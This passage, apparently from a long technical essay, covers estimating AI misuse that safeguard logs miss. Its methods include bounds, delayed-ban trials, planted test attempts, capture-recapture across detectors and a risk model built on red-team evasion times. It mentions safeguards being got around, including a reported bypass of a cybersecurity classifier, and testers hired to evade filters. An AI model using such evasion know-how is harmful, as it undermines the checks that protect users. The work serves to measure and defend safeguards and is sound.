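Statisticians have long complained that worst-case bounds are too wide. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran used such bounds in the 1950s for surveys with missing answers but abandoned them because they were often so conservative. Manski replies that researchers should accept a weak conclusion when their data support nothing stronger. A precise answer based on an assumption that nobody can defend hides the uncertainty without reducing it.

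The bounds can be narrow. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, used an AI model to judge whether videos were harmful. The provider's safety filters refused about 1.1% of the videos, which led to an undercount of the most explicit harms. Even if every refused video was harmful, counting them would raise the overall share by only about one percentage point. The audit also lost videos for other reasons, including some that were no longer available, and had usable verdicts for 5,227 of the 6,068 it sampled. Treating all the others as unknown would make the range about 14 points wide. Saffari and Pierri found harmful content in 35% to 56% of search results, so harmful videos would still clearly be common there.

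A wide range can also rule out a claim. Stoye's upper limit for infections in Italy on 24 April 2020 was more than 50 times the lower limit. Even at the upper limit, at least 0.26% of infected people had died, well above the figures for flu. This was enough to reject the claim, which some people speculated was true that spring, that Covid was no deadlier than flu once huge numbers of uncounted mild infections were included. Similarly, if a developer had promised to keep successful misuse below 10 cases per million sessions, 17 recorded successes in a million sessions would show that it had failed, however many the logs had missed.

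Incomplete data can also be enough to compare two algorithms. For decisions such as bail, where some outcomes are missing, Liu and colleagues can in some cases construct an alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both groups they compare, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. An organisation could then prefer the alternative without knowing how accurate either algorithm is.

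Several wide ranges can also combine into a narrow one. Manski gives an example with three doctors whose records limit patients' survival rate to 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%, respectively. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. A developer could use this method if it assigned accounts at random to different data-storage arrangements and the arrangements did not change what users did. The method would be less reliable if customers had chosen their own arrangements, because those who wanted no records might use the model differently.

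A developer can make a reasonable decision without settling on one estimate. Manski favours minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the action that would have been best had we known the truth. Suppose a stricter safeguard would prevent half of all successful misuse attempts but inconvenience honest users by an amount the developer considers as bad as 30 successes per million sessions.

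The worst-case bounds put the number of successes between 17 and 977. If there are 17, the stricter safeguard would prevent 8.5 at a cost of 30, so adopting it would have a regret of 21.5. If there are 977, it would prevent 488.5 at the same cost, so not adopting it would have a regret of 458.5. The stricter safeguard is therefore the minimax-regret choice.

Under the direction assumption, at most 85 attempts succeed. The greatest regret from not adopting the safeguard is now 12.5, less than the 21.5 from adopting it, so the decision reverses. The developer's most useful next step would be to find out whether attempts missing from its logs succeed more often than logged ones.

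## Collecting data so that the missing attempts can be estimated

A developer whose bounds are too wide can change what data it collects. The easiest change is to save each attempt before any safeguard acts on it, because some attempts are missing only because a safeguard acted first.

### Recording a request before acting on it

If the system records each request before a filter acts on it, the developer can block the request and still review it. The record should contain the request, the classifier's score, the action that followed, and the time of each.

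Saving the filter's score for each request helps a developer decide whether to change the blocking threshold. Suppose a filter blocks requests that score above 0.8, and the developer is considering lowering the threshold to 0.7. The developer can use the saved scores to find the past requests that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 and check how many were misuse. It couldn't identify these requests if it had saved only whether each one was blocked.

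The developer needs a record of the action the safeguard took because acting on a prediction changes what happens next. The same problem arises when a hospital treats patients whom an algorithm has flagged. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reports a simulation in which extra treatment made a hospital model's measured accuracy fall sharply, although its true accuracy had not changed. A hospital that relied on the measured accuracy might abandon a good model.

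A change to an earlier check can also alter the figures from a later one. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes this effect at online shops and booking sites. When a company updates the fraud check at login, different fraudsters reach the check at payment, so the payment check's figures shift even though that check has not changed. In the same way, a stricter identity check could make an AI developer's input filter appear to face less misuse. The record should therefore include the version of every check that a request passed through.

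Analysts can tell whether a safeguard acted soon enough only if they know when it acted and when the harm occurred. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an organisation can learn from existing logs before it changes the rules for an AI agent. In its example, a monitor scores each step of a run, and a proposed rule would stop the run at the first score above 0.94. The logged run had no such rule, and its four steps scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, so the rule would have stopped it at the third step. That would have prevented a harmful action at the fourth step but not one at the second. If the log records only that harm occurred somewhere in the run, analysts cannot tell whether the rule would have prevented it.

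From 300 logged runs, Zhao and colleagues could certify, with 95% confidence, that the chance of harm under a stopping rule was at most 6.4% if the log recorded harm step by step, and at most 15.9% if it did not. A second set of logs gave limits of 5.1% and 11.1%. Collecting more runs without the step-by-step record would not remove the ambiguity. Chatbot conversations raise the same problem, because a filter that stops a conversation at the sixth message may have let through useful help at the fourth.

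If a log was made under a lenient stopping rule, it contains everything that a stricter rule would have cut off, so the developer can work out where the stricter rule would have stopped each run and ignore the rest. To estimate what a looser rule would have allowed, the developer needs new data or bounds, because the log has nothing after each stop. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise organisations to log under the most permissive rule that is still safe.

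Replaying old logs in this way assumes that nothing else changes and that nobody acts differently because they expect the new rule. When Zhao and colleagues told their agent about the rule, it gave up more often than the replay had predicted. People who know about a filter may also give up more often.

### Scoring traffic silently

A developer can also run a new filter on live traffic for a while without letting it block anything. Hospitals run silent trials like this for new warning models. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running such models inside electronic medical records, says that silent trials test a model more reliably than old records do because they take place in the setting where staff will use it. They can also reveal a badly chosen test group, such as one that excluded patients based on facts not yet known at the time of the prediction.

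The silent period gives a baseline for misuse from before users could react to blocking. Suppose a developer scores traffic silently for a month, and reviewers confirm 100 misuse attempts per million sessions among the requests that the new filter flags. The developer then turns on blocking, saving each request first, and reviewers confirm 60 per million the next month. Missing records can't explain the fall, because blocked requests were saved. Users may have given up or disguised their requests, blocks may have ended conversations before their purpose was clear, or something unrelated may have changed. The developer can't tell these explanations apart from the two rates alone.

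The new filter does not protect users during the silent month, so the method suits a rule added on top of existing ones but would be a poor choice for a filter meant to close a known and serious gap.

Even perfect records would leave out every attempt that a ban or deterrence prevented. Recording attempts before safeguards remove them can raise *c*, the recording fraction, but gives no information about *a*, the share of would-be attempts that users still make.

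### Banning some accounts a week later

To estimate *a*, a developer has to observe how users behave when they face less of the safeguard, and it can choose those users at random. For example, a developer might flag 10,000 accounts for low-severity misuse, such as writing spam. It bans 9,500 of them immediately and a randomly chosen 500 a week later, while its filters continue to block harmful outputs for everyone.

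The 500 accounts make 150 further attempts during the week, or 0.3 each. Because the developer picked them at random, the other 9,500 would have made attempts at about the same rate, so banning them immediately hides about 2,850 attempts that week. Banning all 10,000 at once would hide about 3,000.

The general method is to divide each attempt by the chance that its account had of getting the delay:

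estimated attempts without immediate bans = sum of (attempts by each delayed account ÷ its chance of delay)

Here the chance is 0.05 for every account, so the estimate is 150 ÷ 0.05, or 3,000. Pinterest's weighting of sampled items works in the same way. The chances needn't be equal, and a developer might want to delay fewer bans among accounts that seem more dangerous:

| Accounts (invented figures) | Number | Chance of delay | Number delayed | Attempts they make | Weight | Estimated total |
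|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 9,000 | 5% | 450 | 90 | 20 | 1,800 |
| Higher risk | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 12 | 100 | 1,200 |

The weighted total is again 3,000. Without weights, the developer would estimate only about 2,200 attempts for all 10,000 accounts from the 102 attempts by the 460 delayed accounts, because higher-risk accounts make up a tenth of the total but only a fiftieth of those delayed. The weighted estimate is unstable because each higher-risk account had only a small chance of being delayed. If one of the ten that were delayed had made five more attempts, the estimate would have risen by 500.

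The 3,000 attempts are those that the ban removes when the filters are already working. The figure leaves out attempts by users whom the filters have deterred, so it isn't the number of attempts to expect without safeguards. It also covers only one week, so it leaves out attempts that users would have made later. If reviewers recognise only half of the attempts that the delayed accounts make, the true figure is 6,000.

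#### Repeat attempts and returning users

One person's attempts are not independent of each other, which makes the estimate less certain. If the 150 attempts were independent, the 95% interval around 3,000 would be about 2,500 to 3,500. If 30 accounts made five attempts each and the other 470 made none, the interval would be about 2,000 to 4,000. The developer should therefore treat the account, or preferably the person, as the unit of analysis.

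Another problem is that people with several accounts can inflate the estimate. Suppose that 50 of the delayed accounts belong to people whose other account was banned immediately, and that each of them moves one attempt from the banned account to the delayed one. Only 100 of the 150 attempts would then have come from the delayed accounts anyway, and the correct estimate is 2,000. The developer can avoid this by putting all the accounts it can link to one person, for example through a payment card, into the same group.

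Users may also open new accounts after the ban. If the people behind the 9,500 accounts make 950 attempts from new accounts during the week, the bans have removed about 1,900 attempts from the service, not 2,850. The other 950 may already be in the logs under the new accounts. Unless the developer can link old and new accounts, it learns only how many attempts disappear from the banned accounts, not the net reduction across the service.

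#### When a delay is unacceptable

A delayed ban gives users more chances to get past the filters. If 2% of attempts succeed, the 150 extra attempts lead to three successes. A developer might accept three more batches of spam in return for the information. But it could not accept even a small chance of one success in work towards a biological weapon, so it should never delay bans for accounts flagged for severe harms.

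The trial then provides no estimate for those accounts, and spammers' responses to a ban are poor evidence of how a determined attacker would respond.

For severe harms, the developer could instead vary a safeguard that it has not yet introduced. It might keep banning every such account immediately and add a stricter identity check for a random half of new accounts. The trial would not reduce anyone's protection, and the developer would learn what the extra check does, though not what the existing bans prevent. If the check also changes which attempts the developer records, Lee's method for comparing two settings can bound the difference.

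### Payment companies that let some fraud through

Companies that block suspicious card payments have faced this problem for years. They usually learn that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it, which can't happen if the payment was blocked. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one month of training data from eBay contained about 3.91 million blocked payments, which had no fraud labels, and 2.06 million approved payments, which had labels.

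To estimate how much fraud it blocks, the payment company Stripe has let through some of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, explained the method with made-up numbers. Out of a million payments, 100,000 have a risk score above the blocking threshold. The company lets through a random 5% of these, and 4,000 of the resulting 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Since the sample is one in 20, about 80,000 of the payments above the threshold are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below the threshold and go through. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of the 90,000 fraudulent payments, or 89%.

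Manapat then recommended lowering the chance of letting a payment through as its fraud score rises. A payment just above the threshold might well be legitimate, so its outcome is informative. A payment with the highest score is almost certainly fraud, so the company might let it through only once in 1,000 or 10,000 times. For each payment, the company logs the score, the chance of letting it through, what it would normally have done and what it did. It can use the same log to test any number of other thresholds.

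Some payments had such a small chance of being let through that their weights were as high as 10,000. Stripe tracked its estimates over a moving 90-day window, so they changed abruptly whenever one of these payments entered or left it. Repeat attempts also caused trouble, because a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat's answer was to make one random choice for each payment session and let through all of its payments or none.

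Stripe, like a court or a lender, had a record of every case it turned away, but a developer that bans an account has no record of the attempts the ban prevented. The developer can instead delay the ban and keep its output filters on, whereas a payment company has to let the fraud succeed to learn anything. However, the developer cannot tell from the blocked outputs how many attempts would have succeeded without the filters.

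Tax and colleagues at Booking.com write that online businesses commonly keep a control group of payments that they always approve. They warn that fraudsters change their methods when blocked and occasionally retry an old one to see whether it still fails. A business may therefore learn little about this year's attackers from last year's control group.

Not every company can run a control group. Tocker (2022), in *Virtual Control Group*, a paper from Meta, notes that control groups let harmful activity in and that product or regulatory limits often rule them out. Tocker looked for statistical substitutes that estimate the share of blocked users who were really fraudsters. One used the kind of weights described above, but estimated the chances from users' characteristics because nothing had been randomised. In simulations, its estimates were wrong by about 11 percentage points on average, and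 its 95% intervals contained the true value only 24% of the time. The weighting failed because the simulated rule blocked everyone above a certain score, which is the same problem as with judges who detain everyone of a certain type.

A model that predicted fraud from users' characteristics did much better, with an average error of 1.7 points, or 3.6 when the model had the wrong mathematical form. But these predictions require a record of each blocked user or payment, so they can't cover attempts that nobody made.

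### Hospitals that hide some warnings

Medical researchers have also considered using randomisation to keep treatment from distorting the data behind a risk score. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) discusses holding out a random group of patients whose care the score does not influence. Comparing these patients with the rest works like a clinical trial, but the held-out patients lose any benefit of the score.

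Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large such a group should be. Too small a group makes the updated score poor, and too large a group leaves too many patients without a score. They prove that with a well-chosen size, total harm grows no faster than the number of patients to the power of two-thirds, so eight times as many patients means at most about four times the harm, or half as much per patient. They demonstrate the method on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. If the same reasoning carries over to misuse, a developer with many users needs to delay bans for only a small share of them.

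The SCREEN trial in five hospitals shows how to introduce a warning gradually. Its software checked for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerted nurses and doctors. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alerts were hidden in all 45 wards for the first two months. The researchers then made them visible in five more wards every two months, in random order, until every ward had them. The trial began in October 2019 and planned to include 65,250 patients.

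*Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial* explains that the software kept generating alerts while they were hidden, so the hospitals had records of patients whose alerts staff never saw. An AI developer could introduce a filter in the same way, by scoring all traffic silently and switching on blocking for one random group of customers at a time. In any given month, it could compare customers with and without blocking, so a news story or a new model that affected both groups equally would not bias the comparison. SCREEN had such a disturbance when some of its wards took in Covid-19 patients partway through the trial.

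HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that patients were less likely to die in hospital within 90 days on wards where the alerts were visible (29,442 patients) than on wards where they were hidden (30,613 patients). The researchers couldn't have known this in advance, but a developer that delays a safeguard also risks finding out afterwards that it would have helped.

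Randomising whole wards also reduces spillover, which occurs when a measure aimed at one group affects another. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends randomising whole units, hospitals or teams in intensive care. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* reports a trial of drug alerts for patients with kidney injury. Doctors might have learned from the alerts and then treated patients in the other group differently, so the researchers checked whether the alerts had a weaker effect in hospitals where they had run for longer, or among doctors who had already seen more of them. They found no significant sign of either. A developer could likewise check whether the difference between the immediate-ban and delayed-ban groups shrinks over time, as it might if banned users warned others.

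### What changed on Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Developers often change their safeguards for reasons unrelated to measurement, and the logs from before and after a change can still help estimate the missing attempts. For example, the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed several times within a few months.

Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June with broad filters, and Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a day later Anthropic reversed hidden limits on the model's capabilities, after researchers and developers accused the company of secret sabotage.

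*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the US government applied export controls on 12 June after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic introduced its narrower biology filter on 7 August.

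| Date in 2026 | Change to safeguards or access | Other changes around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with broad filters | 30-day retention rule; subscribers get temporary access at no extra cost |
| 12 June | Suspension for all users | Publicity about the suspension |
| 1 July | Return with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | Usage limits for subscribers; later return on outside cloud services; new programme for reporting jailbreaks |
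| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing | Opus 5 now answers rerouted biology requests, where Opus 4.8 did at launch |
| 31 August | Release of Fable 5.1 | Users can move to the newer model |

The suspension could provide evidence about displacement. For almost three weeks, people could not use Fable 5 but could still use Anthropic's other models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers had confirmed 60 attempts a day on Fable 5 and 100 on Opus 4.8, and that the Opus 4.8 count rose to 130 during the suspension. About half of the Fable 5 attempts would seem to have moved to Opus 4.8. The other 30 a day might have stopped or gone to another company. However, the baseline would be weak because Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the suspension, when many people were probably trying it out of curiosity.

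The July change made a rule stricter, so the June logs could help assess it. Anthropic could run the new classifier on stored requests from June and count how many conversations it would have flagged. Suppose it would have flagged 500 per million, and the July logs showed 350 flagged per million. If users had behaved as they did in June, the two figures would be about the same. The shortfall of 150 could mean that some people had given up or reworded their requests, or that the usage limits had changed who was using the model.

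The August change loosened a rule. The July logs hold the biology requests that the old filter sent to Opus, and Anthropic could run the new filter on them to see which would now reach Fable 5. The logs don't show what Fable 5 would have answered or what the users would have asked next. They also leave out people who had stopped asking about biology because the filter caught nearly everything. Some of these people may have returned in August, most of them with harmless questions.

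Cybersecurity requests could serve as a comparison, since the August change did not apply to them. Suppose that after the change, confirmed misuse attempts per million sessions rose from 20 to 30 in biology and from 40 to 44 in cybersecurity. If biology would otherwise have risen by the same 10%, it would have reached 22, so the other 8 would be an estimate of the attempts that the broader filter had kept away. For the July change, biology can serve as the comparison instead. Usage limits affected both subjects, so their effects might cancel out. The effect of the new reporting programme would not cancel out, because the programme invited security researchers to look only for cybersecurity jailbreaks, and their tests could look like misuse in the logs.

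For either comparison, the developer needs a measure that stays the same while the filters change. The developer could keep the old classifier running silently after replacing it, and have reviewers apply one fixed definition of misuse throughout. Otherwise, a change in what the developer recognises as misuse could look like a change in what users do.

The kidney-injury trial shows how misleading a comparison over time can be. Its researchers had planned to compare their results with earlier patients. Among those earlier patients, 16.8% had one of the bad outcomes that the trial counted, compared with 26.8% of the trial's control group, probably because patients were sicker during the Covid pandemic. Neither group had received alerts. If the researchers had given everyone in the trial alerts and compared them only with the earlier patients, useful alerts could have appeared harmful.

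### Privacy, retention and the size of a trial

Recording requests before acting on them means storing the words of many people who have done nothing wrong. Business customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company relaxed the rule less than three months after launch, though it remains the default. The Stack quotes an Anthropic employee as saying that the company had worked with more than 100 customers on a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves.

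Longer retention would make comparisons over time easier. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic would have deleted most business customers' conversations from the first three days of Fable 5 by 12 July, before it could run August's filter on them. But keeping everything for months would expose more private material to theft or misuse and could drive away customers, including some of the people whose behaviour the developer wants to measure. Anthropic limits the risk of reviewers misusing this material by logging each time one opens a conversation, and reviewers can't alter the log.

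A developer can often keep less than the full text. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, a log reduced to the monitor's scores, the harm and cost at each step, and the outcome supported the same limit on harm as the complete record. For a trial of delayed bans, the developer needs little more than each account's group, its chance of delay and its number of confirmed attempts. Reviewers could label the conversations within 30 days, and the developer could then delete the text and keep the counts. But nobody could relabel those conversations if the definition of misuse changed or someone discovered a new trick.

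The size of a trial should depend on the decision it is meant to inform. Suppose the developer would change its policy if immediate bans hid more than 1,000 attempts a week, and suppose attempts come in clusters of five, as before. Delaying 500 bans would give an interval of about 2,000 to 4,000, which is entirely above the threshold. Delaying only 125 would give about 900 to 5,100, which extends just below it, so the answer would be unclear. At a 2% success rate, the larger trial would let through about three extra batches of spam and the smaller one about one. The developer has to decide whether a clear answer justifies letting through two more batches.

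## Checking the logs against independent evidence

Trials like these estimate how many attempts a safeguard prevents, but not how many of the attempts users still make are missing from the logs. To measure that, a developer needs a set of attempts it knows about from another source. The simplest way is for the developer to make the attempts itself.

### Planting known attempts

The developer asks authorised testers to submit misuse attempts through ordinary accounts and to keep their own list of these attempts. Reviewers aren't told which attempts are planted. The developer then counts how many planted attempts were logged as recognised misuse, and removes them from its misuse figures.

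Suppose the testers submit 200 attempts and the developer logs 150. The recording fraction, *c*, is then about 0.75, with a 95% interval of about 0.69 to 0.81. If the logs also hold 240 real attempts, users made about 320. The uncertainty in *c* gives a range of 296 to 348. If the testers submitted 2,000 attempts instead, the interval for *c* would narrow to between 0.73 and 0.77.

Planted attempts give a good estimate only if real attempts are about as likely to be logged. Suppose the 200 planted attempts were 100 crude ones, of which the developer logged 90, and 100 skilled ones, of which it logged 60. If the 240 real attempts in the logs consist of 60 crude and 180 skilled ones, users made about 67 crude attempts and 300 skilled ones, or 367 in all. If the logs instead contain 180 crude and 60 skilled ones, the total is 300. The developer should therefore plant several kinds of attempt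 and correct for each separately, though it can't do this for a kind that its testers never thought of.

Airports have long tested their staff in this way. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real bags, and the airport records how many the security officers notice. At the European airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), officers noticed 88%. But when 51 officers examined 600 of these images, their ratings implied that about a third of all such images had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with a weapon added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with one added to a bag. An officer who learns to spot the fakes could score well and still miss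 real weapons. Likewise, testers who all write in the same style could make a developer's logs look more complete than they are.

Planting attempts can also change how well reviewers spot misuse. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that airport security officers detect a smaller share of threats when threats are very rare, which is one reason airports add fake ones. A developer that plants attempts for a single week may measure how its reviewers perform when misuse is more common than usual.

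The testers should also record which of their attempts succeeded. Suppose 40 of the 200 got past the safeguards, and the developer logged 10 of those 40, along with 140 of the 160 that failed. The overall *c* is still 0.75, but for successes it is only 0.25. If the logs contain 17 successes, the developer should therefore estimate 68 actual successes, rather than the 23 they would get by dividing by 0.75. The 0.25 is based on only 40 attempts, so its interval is wide, from about 0.14 to 0.40.

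Automated checks on AI conversations can miss as much as Bluesky's moderation system did. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that a company used to check the conversations of an AI agent handling transactions, and found that it caught only about 18% to 22% of the kinds of defect present. If a checker catches 20% of defective conversations and reports defects in 10% of all conversations, with no false alarms, the true figure is about 50%. In one case the checker reported no defects, and dividing by the catch rate cannot correct that result, because zero divided by 0.2 is still zero. A developer whose logs contain no misuse needs to run a test with planted attempts before it can conclude much from that.

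For the most dangerous subjects, the testers may have to use substitute questions that trigger the same safeguards without producing hazardous answers. This adds another difference between planted and real attempts. Even perfectly realistic planted attempts can't be used to estimate *a*, the share of would-be attempts that users still make, because the testers make every attempt on their list.

### Comparing two detectors

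Even without planted cases, a developer can learn from how much two detectors' findings overlap. Suppose a real-time classifier finds 60 misuse attempts, a nightly scan of stored conversations finds 50, and 30 attempts appear in both sets. Together they have found 80 different attempts.

If the scan is as likely to find an attempt that the classifier caught as one that it missed, the scan's share of the classifier's cases should match its share of all cases:

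found by both ÷ found by classifier = found by scan ÷ total

30 ÷ 60 = 50 ÷ total

total = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The scan found half of the classifier's cases, so it probably found half of all cases, which leaves about 20 that neither detector found. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked. The method is called capture–recapture, and this version of the formula is called the Lincoln–Petersen estimator.

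The estimate is too low if the detectors tend to miss the same cases. Suppose there are really 200 attempts, and 100 of them are too well disguised for either detector to recognise. The detectors find 60 and 50 cases, with 30 in common, so the estimate is still 100. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015), in *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg*, simulated a less extreme case with a true population of 1,000. Each of two rounds caught half the population, but they had 400 cases in common, instead of the 250 expected from independent rounds. The estimates averaged 625, only slightly more than the 600 or so cases the two rounds had already found.

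The estimate can also be too high. If the classifier ends a conversation before its purpose is clear, the scan may not recognise it as misuse later. Suppose the scan misses 15 of the 30 shared cases this way. It then finds 35 cases in total, and the estimate rises to 60 × 35 ÷ 15, or 140, although the true number is still 100.

Real detectors often miss the same cases. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared programs that detect AI-written text. Two of them had nearly independent false positives on 1.77 million web pages written by people. They wrongly flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But their misses on text that AI had helped to write had a correlation of 0.27 in one data set and 0.18 in another, so an estimate that assumed independence would understate how common such text is. A correlation of 0.2 between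 the classifier and the scan would raise their shared cases from 30 to about 35 and lower the estimate from 100 to about 86. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found that the safeguards it tested did not fail independently, and that estimates based on testing each safeguard alone overstated how well the whole set worked.

A second source of a different kind can help a lot. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture–recapture on the recorded actions of AI agents, where the true number was known. Each run replayed 316 to 353 actions, such as changing a customer's record. Two activity logs recorded them through relay programs, which Theodoro shut down together for 15 to 45 seconds. On average, one log missed 19% of the actions and the other missed 30%. With these two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs,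 and the estimates averaged 54 actions too low, because both logs had lost the same stretch of activity.

Theodoro then added a record of the system's final state. The outages didn't affect this record, but it missed any action the agent had later undone or overwritten. The interval now contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had planned 300 runs and excluded 23 for technical faults, many of them apparently caused by the laptop running the tests. Counting all 23 as failures would leave it unclear whether the method met its target of 90%.

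Other tests by Theodoro, which used simulated losses, show that the method can easily fail without warning. When the logs lost actions at a rate only a fifth higher for those the final-state record could not capture than for others, the interval contained the true number 19% of the time and was hardly wider than before. In one setting, matching records by what an action did, rather than by an exact identifier, reduced how often the interval contained the true number to 40%. A developer faces the same difficulty when deciding whether two detectors have flagged one attempt or two similar ones.

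Two misuse classifiers that read the same text are a bit like the two logs affected by the same outage. A customer's complaint or a police report is closer to the final-state record. But people who misuse a model often try to avoid being recorded, which nobody in Theodoro's main experiment did.

Capture–recapture also requires every case to have some chance of being found. An attempt has no chance if the user never made it or if the system discarded it before either detector could read it, and adding more detectors wouldn't change this. The method can estimate how much misuse the developer's reviewers have failed to recognise, but estimating the number of would-be attempts still requires *a*.

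### A lower bound from cases found once

With several detectors, a developer can use a formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which needs only the number of detectors and two counts of cases. Write *f*₁ for the number of cases that exactly one detector found, *f*₂ for the number that exactly two found, and *M* for the number of detectors. Then:

estimated missed cases = ((*M* − 1) ÷ *M*) × *f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂)

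If most of the known attempts were found by only one detector, many more were probably missed. Suppose ten detectors find 90 attempts, 40 of them found by only one detector and 20 by exactly two. The formula gives 0.9 × 1,600 ÷ 40, or 36 missed attempts, for a total of 126.

When some cases are harder to find than others, the formula gives a lower bound on average, because the hard cases add more to the number missed than to the number found once or twice. Böhning and van der Heijden simulated a population of 200 in which each round had a 30% chance of finding each member of one half and a 5% chance of finding each member of the other. The estimate was 54 too low on average with five rounds and 34 too low with ten.

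Ecologists use the same formula without the factor for *M* to estimate how many species a survey has missed. For surveys in which no species turned up exactly twice, *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* gives *f*₁ × (*f*₁ − 1) ÷ 2 instead. Dropping the factor for *M* changes the estimate little with ten detectors but doubles it with two. For the classifier and the scan, *f*₁ is 50 and *f*₂ is 30, so the full formula gives 21 missed attempts and the shorter one gives 42. The full formula's total is 101, slightly above the earlier 100, because it treats the two detectors as equally sensitive.

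The bound also assumes that one detection doesn't make another less likely. In the example where blocks hid 15 cases from the scan, *f*₁ would be 65 and *f*₂ would be 15, so the supposed lower bound would be about 150 even though the true number was 100.

### Estimating risk without user logs

A developer can also try to estimate risk without counting what users did. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues does this for long campaigns by novices who want to cause large-scale harm. It combines several inputs:

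- Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, *n*, and the damage from each success, *D*.
- They also estimate how long people will keep trying before they stop.
- They judge how likely a person is to succeed after a given time without the AI assistant, and use tests of the model's abilities to estimate the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards.
- Testers measure how much extra time it takes to get past the safeguards.

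Write *f*(*t*) for how common it is to spend time *t* on an attempt, and *p*(*t*) for the chance of succeeding in that time. The average chance of success is then:

*S* = ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) *dt*

The risk that the assistant adds is the difference between the world with the protected assistant and the world without any assistant:

added risk = *n* × *D* × (*S* with protected assistant − *S* with no assistant)

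The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. If a person needs *r* requests and could make *Q* a day on an unprotected model, the requests take *r*/*Q* days. Getting past the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days, so the person's chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with safeguards equals their chance after *r*/*Q* days without them.

The following figures are invented. They are based on the assumption that safeguards triple the time everything takes, so six months of work achieves what two months would without them.

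| Time spent | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 80% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 6 months | 20% | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% |

If there were ten attempts a year and each success caused $100 million in damage, the assistant would add $64 million a year in expected damage without safeguards and $8 million with them.

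To measure the extra time, the testers try to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests written by experts. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful it is compared with the unprotected model's answer. A curve for each tester then shows how many requests they had completed after a given number of hours. Clymer and colleagues want this test to err towards overstating the risk, so they propose hiring people who are better at evading safeguards than a typical novice, paying them for success and letting them start with the easiest requests. They also advise against using testers who own shares in the company, since they would gain from a quick release.

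Account bans could spoil this test just as they spoil the logs. If the developer banned a tester after 12 hours, it would learn nothing about what that person could have done in the next 40. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave bans out of the main test. Instead, the system tells testers when it would have banned them, adds time to their score, and lets them keep working. The added time still gives them a reason to avoid bans.

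A separate group of testers measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts adjust this figure for illegal methods that the testers can't try. Suppose a tester completes ten requests in 40 hours and would have received three bans, and each new account takes 6 hours. The developer adds 18 hours for the bans and records ten requests in 58 hours, which keeps the whole curve while including the time the bans would have added.

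A developer can't get the number of attempts, *n*, from this kind of test. In the safety case, *n* is an expert judgement that the model holds fixed from year to year. The result is proportional to *n*, so it depends directly on an assumption about the quantity missing from the logs. If the developer's limit in the invented example were $15 million a year, the assistant would be acceptable with ten attempts a year but not with twenty.

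Gaps in the logs don't affect the experts' figure unless the experts based it on the logs. The developer can also partly check the figure against the logs. If the experts assume ten serious campaigns a year and investigators have already found fifteen, the assumption is too low. Finding only three wouldn't show that it was too high. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally more useful than no model.

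Their formula also uses the same *n* with and without the assistant, which leaves out people who would attempt something only because an AI could help. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) allows for this by modeling AI's effect on the number of cyberattacks separately from its effects on their chance of success and the size of the targets. But its estimates of these effects also come from experts. The study combines their answers into a range, which shows how uncertain the experts are but can't correct an error they all share.

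### Forecasting rare answers from test queries

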